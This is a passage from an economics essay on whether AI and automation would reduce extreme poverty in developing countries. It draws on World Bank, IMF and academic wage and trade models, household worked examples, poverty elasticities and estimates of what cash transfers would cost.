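The World Bank is much more hopeful in its public statements than Latham-Proença. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline", and the Bank says AI could let them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The main evidence is about jobs.

| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
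|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become significantly more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Generative AI, the type behind ChatGPT, produces text, images and computer code. These figures suggest that poor countries would lose fewer jobs to it and gain nearly as much from it. But they show only which jobs today's software could affect, and firms and workers may not use it. The World Bank expects that by 2035, 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will involve tasks that AI could affect if progress is moderate, and more than half will if AI spreads to routine manual work.

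The claim about a decade and a century refers to services that need scarce expertise, such as diagnosis, teaching and farming advice. The World Bank's growth estimates are far more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s, which would make output about 8% higher after ten years than it would be without AI. In rich countries, growth would rise from 1.2% to 3.6%.

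Developing economies would still grow faster than rich ones in that scenario, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. The group includes China and India, so its average does not reliably represent the countries where most extremely poor people live.

The World Bank's scenarios point to a wider gap between countries. In its baseline, the difference in the share of people using AI grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, even though use in developing countries rises more than tenfold. The report says there is a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries. AI could still help developing countries solve problems faster while the gap widens, because other countries could improve more.

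Other organisations' estimates are similar in size, though they measure different things:

| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, as reported by Coefficient Giving | Extra output in Sub-Saharan Africa over ten years, with high adoption | About 4% |
| IMF working paper on AI use | Value of the time AI already saves each year | $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), as reported by the World Bank | Extra world trade by 2040 | 34% to 37% |

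The first estimate adds only about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Fan and Nguyen (2026) produced the second, in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, by valuing the hours saved at the wages paid for them. Output would rise by that much only if workers used the time to produce more. They also find that AI spreads to a wider range of work more slowly in countries where English isn't an official language.

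The WTO expects AI to make trade cheaper by automating customs paperwork, translating documents and organising supply chains. The projected rise in trade of about a third would amount to only around 2% a year, and output would not necessarily grow as much. Poor countries' share of the gains would depend on whether they have something to sell.

*AI and the global productivity divide*, an OECD paper by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, explains why the gains from AI are likely to be smaller in poor countries. Most of the gains so far are in services that depend on knowledge, which make up a small part of poor economies. Firms there seem more optimistic. In the World Bank's survey, firms in the six developing countries expected AI to raise their output per worker by 11% within three years, while US firms expected 7%. But the developing-country estimates ran from 2% in the slow scenario to 21%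 in the fast one, a much wider range than in the US, so these firms are mostly guessing.

### Exports, borrowing and getting the machines

To import cheap goods from automated factories abroad, poor countries would need foreign currency, and most of it comes from exports.

For decades, the most successful poor countries grew by using low wages to make clothes, toys and electronics for richer ones. Korinek and Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that machines which replace labour could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. Latham-Proença makes the same argument about robots in his October 2026 post *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, which deliberately considers something close to the worst case. If factories full of robots can make shirts more cheaply than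 people in Ethiopia, low wages no longer attract orders.

He points out that exports earn the dollars that pay for foreign machinery, bring firms into contact with demanding customers, and give them a market much larger than the one at home. A country that lost its exports would have less money for machines just as machines became the main source of growth, while higher interest rates abroad drew investors away. Lower investment would then reduce production, leaving even less to invest the following year.

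Exporting services could be an alternative, but AI threatens it even sooner. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* says that people in developing countries who work remotely for foreign companies earn two to four times as much as factory workers. AI that could do the same work would probably be cheaper. Tadepalli thinks growth through exported services, such as call centres, is over. The evidence so far is less clear. In South Asia, job advertisements for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace have fallen by about 20%. But the World Bank reports that some studies find AI increases the amount of work rich countries send abroad, some find a decrease and some find no effect.

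Some exports from low- and middle-income countries could grow. These countries already supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, such as chips, electronics and data-centre parts. The five largest suppliers in the group are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, all middle-income countries. Latham-Proença expects the poorest countries to see more demand mainly for their minerals, energy and tourism.

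So he thinks poor countries should focus on acquiring productive machines. Governments should find out what stops their firms from investing in them, such as a lack of finance, power or skills, and remove the obstacle. A firm that buys a machine earns more and can buy another, which begins to reverse the cycle that kept the country poor.

Tadepalli finds importing machines the most promising strategy because machines can arrive faster than skills. Educating a generation takes decades, while a ship can deliver self-driving tractors or crop-spraying drones in weeks. The difficulty is paying for them. A country can borrow abroad, but that gets more expensive if AI raises interest rates, as Tadepalli expects. It can also do what several East Asian governments did and make people save at very low interest rates so that companies can borrow cheaply, but this takes money from savers in a country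 where many people have little to save.

Some of AI's benefits could arrive without much capital. Agricultural research concentrates on crops and climates in the United States because developing varieties for poor countries rarely pays. Tadepalli suggests that AI could lower the cost enough to make it worthwhile. Seed is much easier to copy than a tractor, and farmers without robots, or even reliable electricity, could plant it. AI-generated weather forecasts already help farmers in places with few agricultural experts, according to the World Bank, and they can reach a basic phone. Gains like these are the most likely to reach rural Africa early, though a new crop variety would still need years of local field trials.

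## What poor households would earn, own and be able to buy

Cheaper goods help a poor household only if it can still pay for them, which is step 5 of the argument. The machines that lower prices may also do the work the household depends on for income, so its income could fall too.

### A household whose wage and prices both fall

Suppose a household earns $10 a day and spends $5 on food and $5 on everything else. Machines then halve its wage, make food 20% cheaper and make everything else 90% cheaper.

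A constant-share price index assumes that the household keeps spending half its money on food, whatever happens to prices. On that assumption, prices overall fall to

0.8^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.28

of their old level. The wage falls to 0.50 of its old level, so the household is 0.50 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.8 times, better off. But its whole wage now buys only 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 63%, of the food it used to buy, a fall of 38%.

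The index reaches 1.8 only if the household eats 38% less and buys five times as many other goods, which few poor families would choose to do. A stricter test is whether it can still afford everything it used to buy. The same food now costs $4 and the same other goods cost 50 cents, which leaves the household 50 cents to spare. It is better off, but by much less than an index of 1.8 implies.

Households in extreme poverty would fail this test, because they spend about two-thirds of their money on food. Someone who had lived on $1.95 a day would earn 98 cents, less than the $1.04 that the food they used to eat would cost. The constant-share index still shows a gain of 25%.

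The household in the last row of the table is worse off on every measure, even though other goods are again 90% cheaper, because its wage falls by 80% and food stays at its old price.

| Household | Purchasing power, constant-share index | Share of its old purchases it can afford | Food its whole wage buys, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half spent on food, wage down 50%, food 20% cheaper | 1.8 times | 111% | 63% |
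| Two-thirds spent on food, same changes | 1.25 times | 88% | 63% |
| Half spent on food, wage down 80%, food price unchanged | 0.63 times | 36% | 20% |

If food became 20% cheaper and other goods 90% cheaper, a household that spends half its wage on food could lose up to 55% of that wage and still buy everything it bought before. A household that spends two thirds of its wage on food could lose only 43%. The average gain across all households could therefore be large even if the poorest ate less.

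### What full automation would do to wages

Average wages have risen over two centuries of automation, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out, but earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. AGI could replace people at every task. Economic models give different predictions of what workers would then earn.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a fairly hopeful answer. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He models an economy where computing can do every kind of work, including physical work. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is essential for growth, and firms eventually automate all of it. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it.

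In this economy, a worker who competes with machines earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is the output that one more unit of computing adds. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the amount of computing needed to replace the worker at the hardest task they can do. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes five units of computing, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere, the bookkeeper earns $10 an hour. At a higher wage, firms would use the machine. People in the work that firms leave to them earn less than their replacement would cost, which is why firms don't automate it.

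Better software would lower the bookkeeper's wage if it made bookkeeping easier to automate relative to other work. If it instead halved the computing needed for every job, each unit of computing would also produce twice as much, and the two effects would cancel out, leaving the wage unchanged.

Total output in the model is roughly A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing and H is the computing needed to replace all its workers. If Q grows and H doesn't, output keeps rising but wages stay the same. Labour's share of income is then H ÷ (Q + H), which is half when Q equals H, 1% when Q is 99 times H, and approaches zero as Q keeps growing.

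Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and all the world's computers together can do about 10^21. That makes the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while the world has billions of workers. But if AI needs far less computing than a brain to do the same paid work, labour's share would fall much sooner.

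Restrepo also shows that total wages would not end up below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could still produce what they used to without AI, and employers would organise them that way if it were worth more than their work alongside AI.

The proof covers only workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal while others gained. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but people in a zone without AI would also need land and machines, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks the harm would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land.

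Korinek and Suh get a much worse result, mainly because they start from a different economy. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all. Korinek and Suh start from one like a rich country today, where workers are scarce and each has plenty of machines. That scarcity keeps wages high, and full automation ends it. With their parameter values, the wage falls 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50 units of output per worker.

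In the same equations, a country with fewer than half as many machines per worker would start from a wage of 0.67, which would fall by only 25%. The fall would be smaller because wages in poor countries include less of this scarcity premium.

The 64% figure also depends on the assumption that machines are equally good at every task. In this model, machines that reduce wages less also add less to output. If it took three times as much machinery to match a person at the tasks that people still do, the wage would fall by about 35%, but long-run growth would be about 8% a year instead of 18%.

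Before full automation, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but the supply of new machines limits their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in the United States has been 1.7% since 1950, far below both thresholds.

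Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some tasks to people. Wages collapse at first and take about nine years to begin recovering, which is a long time for a family without savings. The recovery starts once firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its traditional pace. Wages eventually fall to 0.14, the lowest return at which owners still replace worn-out machines.

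Wages fall most steeply in Hanson's model, where they drop as fast as computer prices once computers can do people's jobs more cheaply. If computer prices halve every two years, a worker would earn about 3% of the starting wage after ten years, possibly too little to live on. The result depends on his assumption of diminishing returns to all inputs together, meaning that each extra machine or worker adds less to output.

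A preference for work done by humans could prevent the collapse in wages in either model. Hanson finds that wages rise with output if people keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of jobs that society may choose not to automate. Poor households would gain only if they could get such jobs or sell something to the people who did.

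### Why poor countries' wages might hold up at first

Machines can't push down wages where workers already cost less than the machines, so for some years workers in places like Lilongwe could earn the same pay while imports got cheaper. If a $1 bag of flour fell to 76 cents because foreign suppliers had automated, the same wage would buy about a third more flour.

The result reverses when machines can do the worker's job for a tenth of the present wage. If the same were true throughout the supply chain, the bag of flour would cost 44.5 cents. A mill worker who had to match the machine's cost would earn 90% less, and the wage would buy only 22% as much flour as before. The price would fall less than the wage because it also includes land costs and profit margins, which don't fall.

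### Families that buy food and farmers who sell it

Most workers in extreme poverty farm, so what cheaper food does to them depends on how much of it they grow themselves:

Gain = fall in the price of food × (food eaten − food grown)

The table applies this to four people who each consume $1.95 a day, of which $1.30 is food. The price of food halves, and nothing else changes.

| Person | Food grown a day, at old prices | Gain or loss a day |
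|---|---|---|
| Labourer without land | None | +65 cents |
| Labourer with a small plot | 65 cents | +33 cents |
| Farmer who grows just enough to eat | $1.30 | None |
| Farmer with a surplus | $1.95 | −33 cents |

The farmer with a surplus still eats as well as before, but has only half as much money for soap, medicine and school fees. If those also became 50% cheaper, the loss would disappear. If food became 20% cheaper and everything else 90% cheaper, as in the first household's case, this farmer would be much better off, because the surplus would sell for 52 cents and buy what used to cost $5.20.

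If machines make factory goods much cheaper and land stays scarce, farmers who own land gain, because a sack of maize buys more goods than before and their land becomes more valuable. Labourers without land have no such protection from a falling wage.

The danger for farmers is that higher yields elsewhere will lower food prices. Suppose better seed doubles harvests and halves the price of food. A farmer who has the seed and grows more than the family eats can sell $1.30 worth of food, up from 65 cents' worth before. But if foreign farmers get the seed ten years earlier, the farmer spends those years selling the old surplus at half the old price. Delays in adoption therefore matter more to people who sell food than to people who buy it.

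These examples leave out wages, which connect them. A landless labourer may work for the farmer with the surplus, who would have less money to pay for help. The effect on poverty also depends on how many poor households are in each group, which varies by country.

### When a country's exports lose value

A whole country can be in the position of the farmer whose crop has lost value. This happens when its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, get worse. Suppose a country sells shirts to buy wheat, and automation abroad cuts the price of shirts by 80% and the price of wheat by 20%. Both goods are cheaper, but the country is poorer because each shirt it sells now buys only a quarter as much wheat.

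Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show when a new technology makes a developing country poorer while the world gets richer. World output depends on capital and labour, and the developing country exports only the product of its labour. Suppose capital earns a third of world income and there are two units of capital for each unit of labour. If a new technology raises capital's share to 40%, world output rises by about 5% but wages fall by about 6%. The country's income also falls by about 6%.

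Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and imports its food. If its people already live close to subsistence, the loss could push unskilled workers below it. Within a country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers, but no institution has the power to do this between countries.

In the long run, investment in new machines may raise wages again. In the version with only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off. In the version that adds land or minerals, the owners of those resources may take all the long-run gains from higher productivity, and they do if machines can fully replace workers. A poor country with copper or good farmland might then do well, but its poorest people would benefit only if they owned some of the land or the government shared the income from the mines.

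### A model of robots in rich and poor countries

The International Monetary Fund paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich region and a poor one. Output per person is 15 times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries. Firms use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any technology that replaces labour. The model then doubles the productivity of robots in both regions.

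The result depends on how easily robots replace workers, which the model measures with the elasticity of substitution. The ratio of robots per worker in the rich region to robots per worker in the poor region equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power of this elasticity. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region and the elasticity is one, its firms use ten times as many robots per worker. At an elasticity of three, they use a thousand times as many, so better robots help the rich region far more.

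At that elasticity, output in the rich region eventually rises by 39%, and the poor region gains much less. At an elasticity of one, the two regions gain equally. To support a value above one, Alonso and colleagues compare 43 countries in 2010 and find that 1% higher wages went with about 1.65% more industrial robots per factory worker. This is only a rough guide, because high-wage countries also differ in other ways.

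The poor region's output also falls for a time because its savings are invested in robots in the rich region, and its wages take longer to recover than the rich region's. Benzell and Ye found a similar effect on investment. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, also expect the rising cost of capital to slow growth in emerging economies at first.

In the final state of the model, people in the poor region earn interest on the savings they lent abroad, so they consume more than they produce. If the government blocks lending abroad, output hardly falls during the transition, but the region loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Families on $1.95 a day have very little to lend, however, so most of the interest would go to better-off people in their country.

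A second version of the model has two goods and two kinds of worker, and robots replace only workers without much education. Poor countries specialise in the good that needs many of these workers, and its price falls. These countries' output can then fall permanently, even though robots have improved everywhere. If robots replaced educated workers instead, this price effect would reverse.

### When AI replaces educated workers first

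A 2026 exercise studies that opposite case using the Heckscher-Ohlin model, a standard theory of trade. In this model, countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in abundance, so Bangladesh sells clothes and Taiwan sells microchips. Trade gives workers with the same skills the same pay in every country, so the North is richer than the South only because it has more skilled workers.

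In the exercise, AI can replace skilled workers but not unskilled ones. As AI work becomes abundant, skilled pay falls and unskilled pay rises, because each kind of work makes the other more valuable. In the extreme case, both kinds of worker earn the same. The South has more unskilled workers, so average wages in North and South converge.

Incomes still diverge, because the owners of models, chips and data centres collect AI rents. The exercise assumes that the North owns 80% of this AI capital and the South 20%. The South would need to own about two-thirds to stop the gap in income per person from widening. Its actual share is in the low single digits.

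The reason the South needs so much is that it has about 80% of the people. If AI rents made up nearly all income, income per person in the North as a multiple of the South's would be

4 × (1 − s) ÷ s

where s is the South's share of the rents.

| South's share of AI rents | Northern income as a multiple of Southern income |
|---|---|
| 3% | 129 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 45% | 5 |
| 67% | 2 |
| 80% | 1 |

The two-thirds threshold therefore depends on how much richer the North was at the start. If it started out five times as rich, a share of 45% would stop the gap from widening. With a share of 3%, the gap would widen from almost any realistic starting point, provided that rents did grow to dominate income.

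The paper presenting this exercise calls its model "especially wrong" in several ways. Differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries. AI might help skilled workers instead of replacing them, which would benefit rich countries more. The model also has no growth, so it leaves out countries that catch up by educating their people. In the exercise the South probably still gets richer in absolute terms, so a wider gap need not mean more poverty.

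The Heckscher-Ohlin exercise and the second version of the IMF model give different results for wages because they assume that machines replace different workers. So far, AI has advanced faster in office work than in physical work, which fits the Heckscher-Ohlin exercise better. If capable robots arrive later, poor countries could see their relative wages rise for some years and then fall.

### Who owns the machines

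The poor are unlikely to own much of the capital that would earn the income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

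Everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly. If income shifts from work to capital, it shifts from the most evenly spread source of income to one of the least. For a country behind the frontier, some of that income also goes abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to people in such a country whether foreign owners or independent AI systems collect the money.

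A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre earns money from the lease and the electricity, but those payments stay much the same however valuable AI becomes. The higher margins go to the owners of the chips and models. A country could gain from those margins without building its own AI models, by buying shares in foreign companies or supplying a part that they need.

### If competition leaves little rent to own

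If competition passes most of the gains on to users, ownership will matter less than these models suggest. The Heckscher-Ohlin paper acknowledges this, and states that its result depends on AI companies having some market power.

That would change their result substantially. If competition kept AI rents to a tenth of world income and wages were equal everywhere, the South's income per person would be about two-thirds of the North's, even if the South received 3% of the rents. AI prices have fallen rapidly, which supports the reply, although chip designers still earn wide margins.

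Competition removes only the income above the normal cost of supplying machines. Whoever pays for the machines still earns a return. In Restrepo's model, every market is competitive, yet the share of income that goes to the owners of computing approaches 100%. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns for a while and then the same return as any other capital. In their automated economy, that return is 40% a year after depreciation, even without a monopoly.

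Competition also benefits people in proportion to how much they buy. A free AI doctor or tutor could be worth a great deal to a family that never had one, even if the family received no share of the profits. But the poorest people spend most of their money on food, and competition between AI companies does not lower the rent on farmland. Price cuts also cannot help a family buy food if its income falls to zero.

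The return on capital also determines how much a family would have to own to do without a wage. At 40% a year, $1,780 of machines would bring in $1.95 a day. If land or minerals slowed growth until the return fell to 4%, the family would need about $17,800 of machines for the same income.

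## How much growth or redistribution it takes to end extreme poverty

Someone living on $2 a day needs a 50% rise in income to reach the extreme poverty line of $3. If poor households keep their incomes, and those incomes grow as fast as average output per person, this takes ln 1.5 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of output per person.

| Growth a year | Years from $2 to $3 a day | Where the rate comes from |
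|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | No growth |
| 0.76% | 54 | Sub-Saharan Africa, 1990 to 2019 |
| 1.8% | 23 | World Bank forecast for Sub-Saharan Africa in 2026 |
| 2% | 20 | Roughly the long-run growth of US output per person |
| 6.07% | 7 | East Asia and Pacific, 1990 to 2019 |
| 18% | 2.4 | Korinek and Suh's model of full automation |

allAfrica's *Nigeria's Economic Growth Insufficient to Reduce Poverty* (2026) reports the 1.8% forecast, which is for output per person. Total output in the region should grow by 4.3%, but the population is also growing quickly. Growth of 1.8% would still be an improvement, since output per person fell by 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024.

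The table assumes that a poor person's income grows at the average rate. In practice it may grow faster, more slowly or not at all.

### What 1% more income does to the poverty rate

The growth elasticity of poverty is the percentage fall in the poverty rate that goes with a 1% rise in average income. Economists usually write it with a minus sign. If 40% of a country's people are poor and the elasticity is 2, a 5% rise in average income cuts the poverty rate by a tenth, from 40% to 36%.

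When every income rises by 1%, only people who had between $2.97 and $3.00 cross the $3 line. So the elasticity depends on what share of the poor live just below the line. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 people are poor. If eight of them are within 3 cents of the line, 1% growth lifts 2% of the poor out of poverty, and the elasticity is 2. If most of the poor live on $1.50 and only two people are that close, the elasticity is 0.5.

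Bourguignon (2002), in *The growth elasticity of poverty reduction*, points out that an identity connects growth, changes in the distribution of income and changes in poverty. Anyone who knows the starting distribution and how it changed can calculate the fall in poverty. Many earlier studies ignored this and fitted one straight line through data from countries with very different distributions.

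The next table shows how much the distribution matters. It assumes that consumption follows a lognormal curve, which economists often use for incomes and which looks like a bell curve with a long tail of rich people. A Gini coefficient of 0.3 describes a fairly equal country and 0.5 a very unequal one.

| Average consumption a day | Share in extreme poverty, Gini 0.3 | Elasticity, Gini 0.3 | Share in extreme poverty, Gini 0.5 | Elasticity, Gini 0.5 |
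|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 61% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.5 |
| $6 | 16% | 2.8 | 40% | 1.0 |
| $12 | 1% | 4.8 | 16% | 1.6 |

Growth reduces extreme poverty slowly where average consumption is close to the poverty line, because many people are far below it. It also reduces poverty slowly where inequality is high. An unequal country with average consumption of $12 a day has the same extreme poverty rate as an equal country with an average of $6.

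A tenfold rise in every income would outweigh these differences. In the poorest and most unequal country in the table, it would cut extreme poverty from 68% to about 3%. So if everyone's income rose in proportion, the tenfold rise in output that Russell describes would almost end extreme poverty by itself.

Ravallion (2022), in *Growth Elasticities of Poverty Reduction*, reports that elasticities calculated in this way are mostly between 1 and 4 in poor countries, with an average of about 2. They change as countries develop. In Indonesia, the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, the World Bank's line at the time, fell from 69% in 1984 to 6% in 2015, and poverty became more responsive to growth. In Côte d'Ivoire, the elasticity fell from 2.9 in 1985 to 1.8 in 2015 as poverty rose, which made it harder for growth to bring poverty back down.

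Actual growth often reduces poverty less than the calculation predicts. For India, the calculated elasticity is 3.2, but the elasticity estimated from 60 years of data is less than half that. One reason is that inequality can rise during growth. In the 1960s Robert Lampman, an adviser to US President Lyndon Johnson, assumed that it wouldn't and projected that poverty in the United States would vanish by 1990.

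Inequality has risen in about half of all periods of growth in developing countries and fallen in the rest. The average is therefore a reasonable guide for a large group of countries but a poor one for any single country.

### What past growth did

*The Growth Elasticity of Poverty* (Wu, Atamanov and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, covers 575 periods between comparable household surveys in 89 countries from 1981 to 2021. On average, a 1% rise in household consumption went with a 2% fall in the poverty rate, which matches earlier studies with far fewer surveys. This relationship hasn't weakened over time, so the recent slowdown in poverty reduction comes mainly from slower growth.

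They also found that a 1% rise in output per person cut the poverty rate by about 1.0% in Sub-Saharan Africa and by 2.5% elsewhere, even after allowing for differences in initial poverty and inequality. The main reason for the gap is that less of Africa's growth showed up in household consumption.

In East Asia and the Pacific, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, the older poverty line, fell from 66% in 1990 to 1% in 2019. China's income per person grew by about 7.6% a year, according to Cust and colleagues, and extreme poverty there almost disappeared. In 1960, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo had twice the output per person of Botswana and Indonesia. Since then, output per person has risen about 15-fold in Botswana but has hardly risen in Zimbabwe and Congo.

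Africa's best years show how growth can leave the number of poor people nearly unchanged. Between 2000 and 2014, output in Sub-Saharan Africa grew by about 5% a year and the poverty rate fell from 56% to 38%. If the population grew by 2.5% a year, it was 41% larger by 2014, and the number of people in poverty fell by only about 4%.

At the currently forecast growth of 1.8% per person and an elasticity of 1.0, the poverty rate falls by 1.8% in a year, but the population grows by about 2.5%, so the number of poor people rises. *Africa's growth continues but so does its poverty* (Mguni, 2026) reports that the World Bank expects more than 46% of people in the region to live on less than $3 a day until 2028. Our World in Data's figure for this year is 43%. The World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026) raised the growth forecasts for nearly three-quarters of the region's countries, but the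 Bank still considers growth too weak to reduce poverty substantially.

Much of this growth comes from mining and energy, which employ few people. Wu and colleagues found that growth helped households less where natural resources made up more of the economy, and more where a larger share of people had electricity, clean water and basic schooling. These are correlations, so they don't prove that building power lines would make growth reach the poor.

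Shaffer's *Growth, Poverty and Immiserizing Growth* defines immiserizing growth, the worst case, as growth that doesn't benefit the poor. India came close to this for decades after independence. According to Ravallion, poverty there hardly fell until the mid-1970s because growth was slow and little of it reached the poor. After the economic reforms of 1991, poverty fell faster even though inequality rose, partly because urban growth began to raise rural incomes.

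All these elasticities come from a period when growth depended on workers. The US research institute Brookings attributes most of the gains poor people made between 1960 and 2010 to more jobs, better wages and higher farm productivity. If AI and robots do most of the work, growth may resemble growth from mining more than growth from Chinese factories, because mining income goes mainly to owners and governments. An elasticity of 2 would then be too optimistic for a country with no means of sharing that income.

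### Growth to a rich-country poverty line

Someone on $3.10 a day is no longer extremely poor by the World Bank's definition, but would be destitute by the standards of any rich country. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, estimates in *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021) that the world economy would have to become at least five times as large to substantially reduce poverty by a rich-country standard.

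Roser uses a poverty line of $30 a day, roughly the level below which rich countries consider people poor. About 85% of the world's people lived below it. In Denmark, his benchmark, 14% of people did, and the average income was $55 a day. In Ethiopia, more than 99% did, and the average income was $3.30 a day, so even sharing income equally within the country would have left everyone there below the line.

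The world's average income was about $16 a day, so raising it to Denmark's $55 means multiplying it by about 3.5. The UN also expected the population to grow by 44% by the end of the century, so the world economy would have to become roughly five times as large. Roser's country-by-country figure is 5.1.

This is a minimum because it assumes three very unlikely things. Every country poorer than Denmark catches up with it and then stops growing, every richer country shrinks to Denmark's level, and every country becomes as equal as Denmark. Roser's other cases show how much inequality matters:

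| What happens to inequality | World economy compared with 2017 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the world has exactly $30 a day | 2.7 times |
| Every country has Denmark's average income and inequality | 5.1 times |
| Average incomes grow by 2% a year everywhere, and countries still below Denmark's level in 2100 catch up | 7.2 times |

The estimate uses 2017 incomes in 2011 prices, and population projections have changed since. Roser notes that some projections had 18% to 20% fewer people, which would lower the minimum to about 4.1 or 4.2 times. But he uses incomes from household surveys, which tend to rise more slowly than GDP as countries get richer, so GDP would have to rise by more.

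A tenfold rise in output is more than any of Roser's cases requires, but he assumes that the poorest countries grow fastest. If every income rose tenfold instead, Ethiopia's average would reach only $33 a day, and probably more than half of Ethiopians would still be below $30. The average Dane's income would rise to $550 a day.

### What it would cost to close the gap with cash

Governments could also end extreme poverty by giving poor people money. The smallest sum that could do this is the poverty gap, the total amount by which all poor people fall short of the poverty line. The average extremely poor person consumes $1.95 a day, $1.05 below the line. For 811 million people, that comes to about $310 billion a year at purchasing power parity. If $1 of purchasing power cost donors 40 cents at market exchange rates, as in the earlier example with shillings, they would pay about $125 billion,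 or a little over 0.1% of world output.

No government could end extreme poverty for that price, because nobody knows what each household consumes. Surveys typically cover between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people. If officials asked every household, some would understate what they had.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost when officials know only what they could check on a visit, such as what a house is made of. It uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's extremely poor people, to predict consumption from such details.

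Suppose consumption per person among large families with mud walls ranges from $1.50 to $5 a day, and the poorest tenth live on less than $1.80. The program gives every such family $1.20 per person a day, which brings nine-tenths of them to at least $3. But a family that already had $5 also gets the $1.20, and a family that had $1.50 still has only $2.70. To leave fewer families below $3, the program has to pay all of them more.

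With such payments, cutting the poverty rate in the 23 countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year at the older $2.15 line. This is 5.5 times what it would cost if officials knew everyone's consumption, but 19% of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line.

A simpler program that gave every eligible household the same amount would cost $243 billion. Targeting helps least in the poorest countries. In Malawi, where most people are below the poverty line, paying everyone would cost little more than trying to pay only the poor.

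Using the $2.15 line again, Sahoo and colleagues put the worldwide cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1% at $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output. In the 23 countries, the cost is 1.6 times as high under the newer $3 line. If the same ratio held worldwide, the total would be about $510 billion a year, or just under 0.5% of world output.

The estimate leaves out several things that could change the cost:

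- Registering households costs about $1 to $3 each, and payment providers often charge 1% to 3% of the money they deliver, so running the program should add little.
- The average country in the study would need transfers worth 11% of its output, while it received aid worth 5% in 2023. Inflows that large would probably push up the exchange rate, which would make the country's exports more expensive.
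- The money could also create jobs. In one large experiment in rural Kenya, village economies grew by $2.50 for every $1 of transfers.
- Families move in and out of poverty, so officials would have to update their information regularly.

The payments would also have to continue every year. Paying $510 billion a year forever would take an endowment of about $10 trillion, at a return of 5%.

### Whether the world is short of output or of willingness to share it

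If 0.3% to 0.5% of world output could nearly end extreme poverty, a lack of output can't be why it still exists. The world spends 2.2% of its output on alcoholic drinks. Between 1990 and 2021, annual world output rose by $51 trillion, and less than 1% of that increase would have covered the $318 billion. Sahoo and colleagues have no doubt that rich countries could pay most or all of that cost.

Rich countries have chosen not to transfer enough money to end extreme poverty. They gave $223 billion in foreign aid in 2023, or 0.21% of world output, and much of it was not cash for the poorest. Most miss the UN's target of giving 0.7% of their output, which Roser cites in another Our World in Data article as a reason to doubt that voters would agree to much larger transfers. Sahoo and colleagues mention a recent study that found majority support for more global redistribution in 11 rich countries,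 but people can support a policy in a survey without voting for it.

This objection is strong against the view that a tenfold rise in output would end poverty automatically, but much weaker against the claim that growth would help. If rich countries kept giving the same share of their output as aid, their aid would grow as they did. They could pay for an extra $510 billion a year without cutting existing aid once they were about 3.3 times as rich as in 2023, provided they spent all of the increase on cash transfers.

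Growth in poor countries also reduces the sum needed to end extreme poverty. If the income of someone on $1.95 a day grows 2% a year, it will reach about $2.38 after ten years, which cuts the gap to the $3 line by about two-fifths.

Growth can also reach people whom transfers miss. A poverty rate of 1% still means about 80 million people, and some of them live in places where no program can safely deliver money. Brookings notes that extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in a few fragile states. But those states also attract little private investment, and a government that can't run a payment system probably can't provide reliable power for factories either, so growth may miss the same people.

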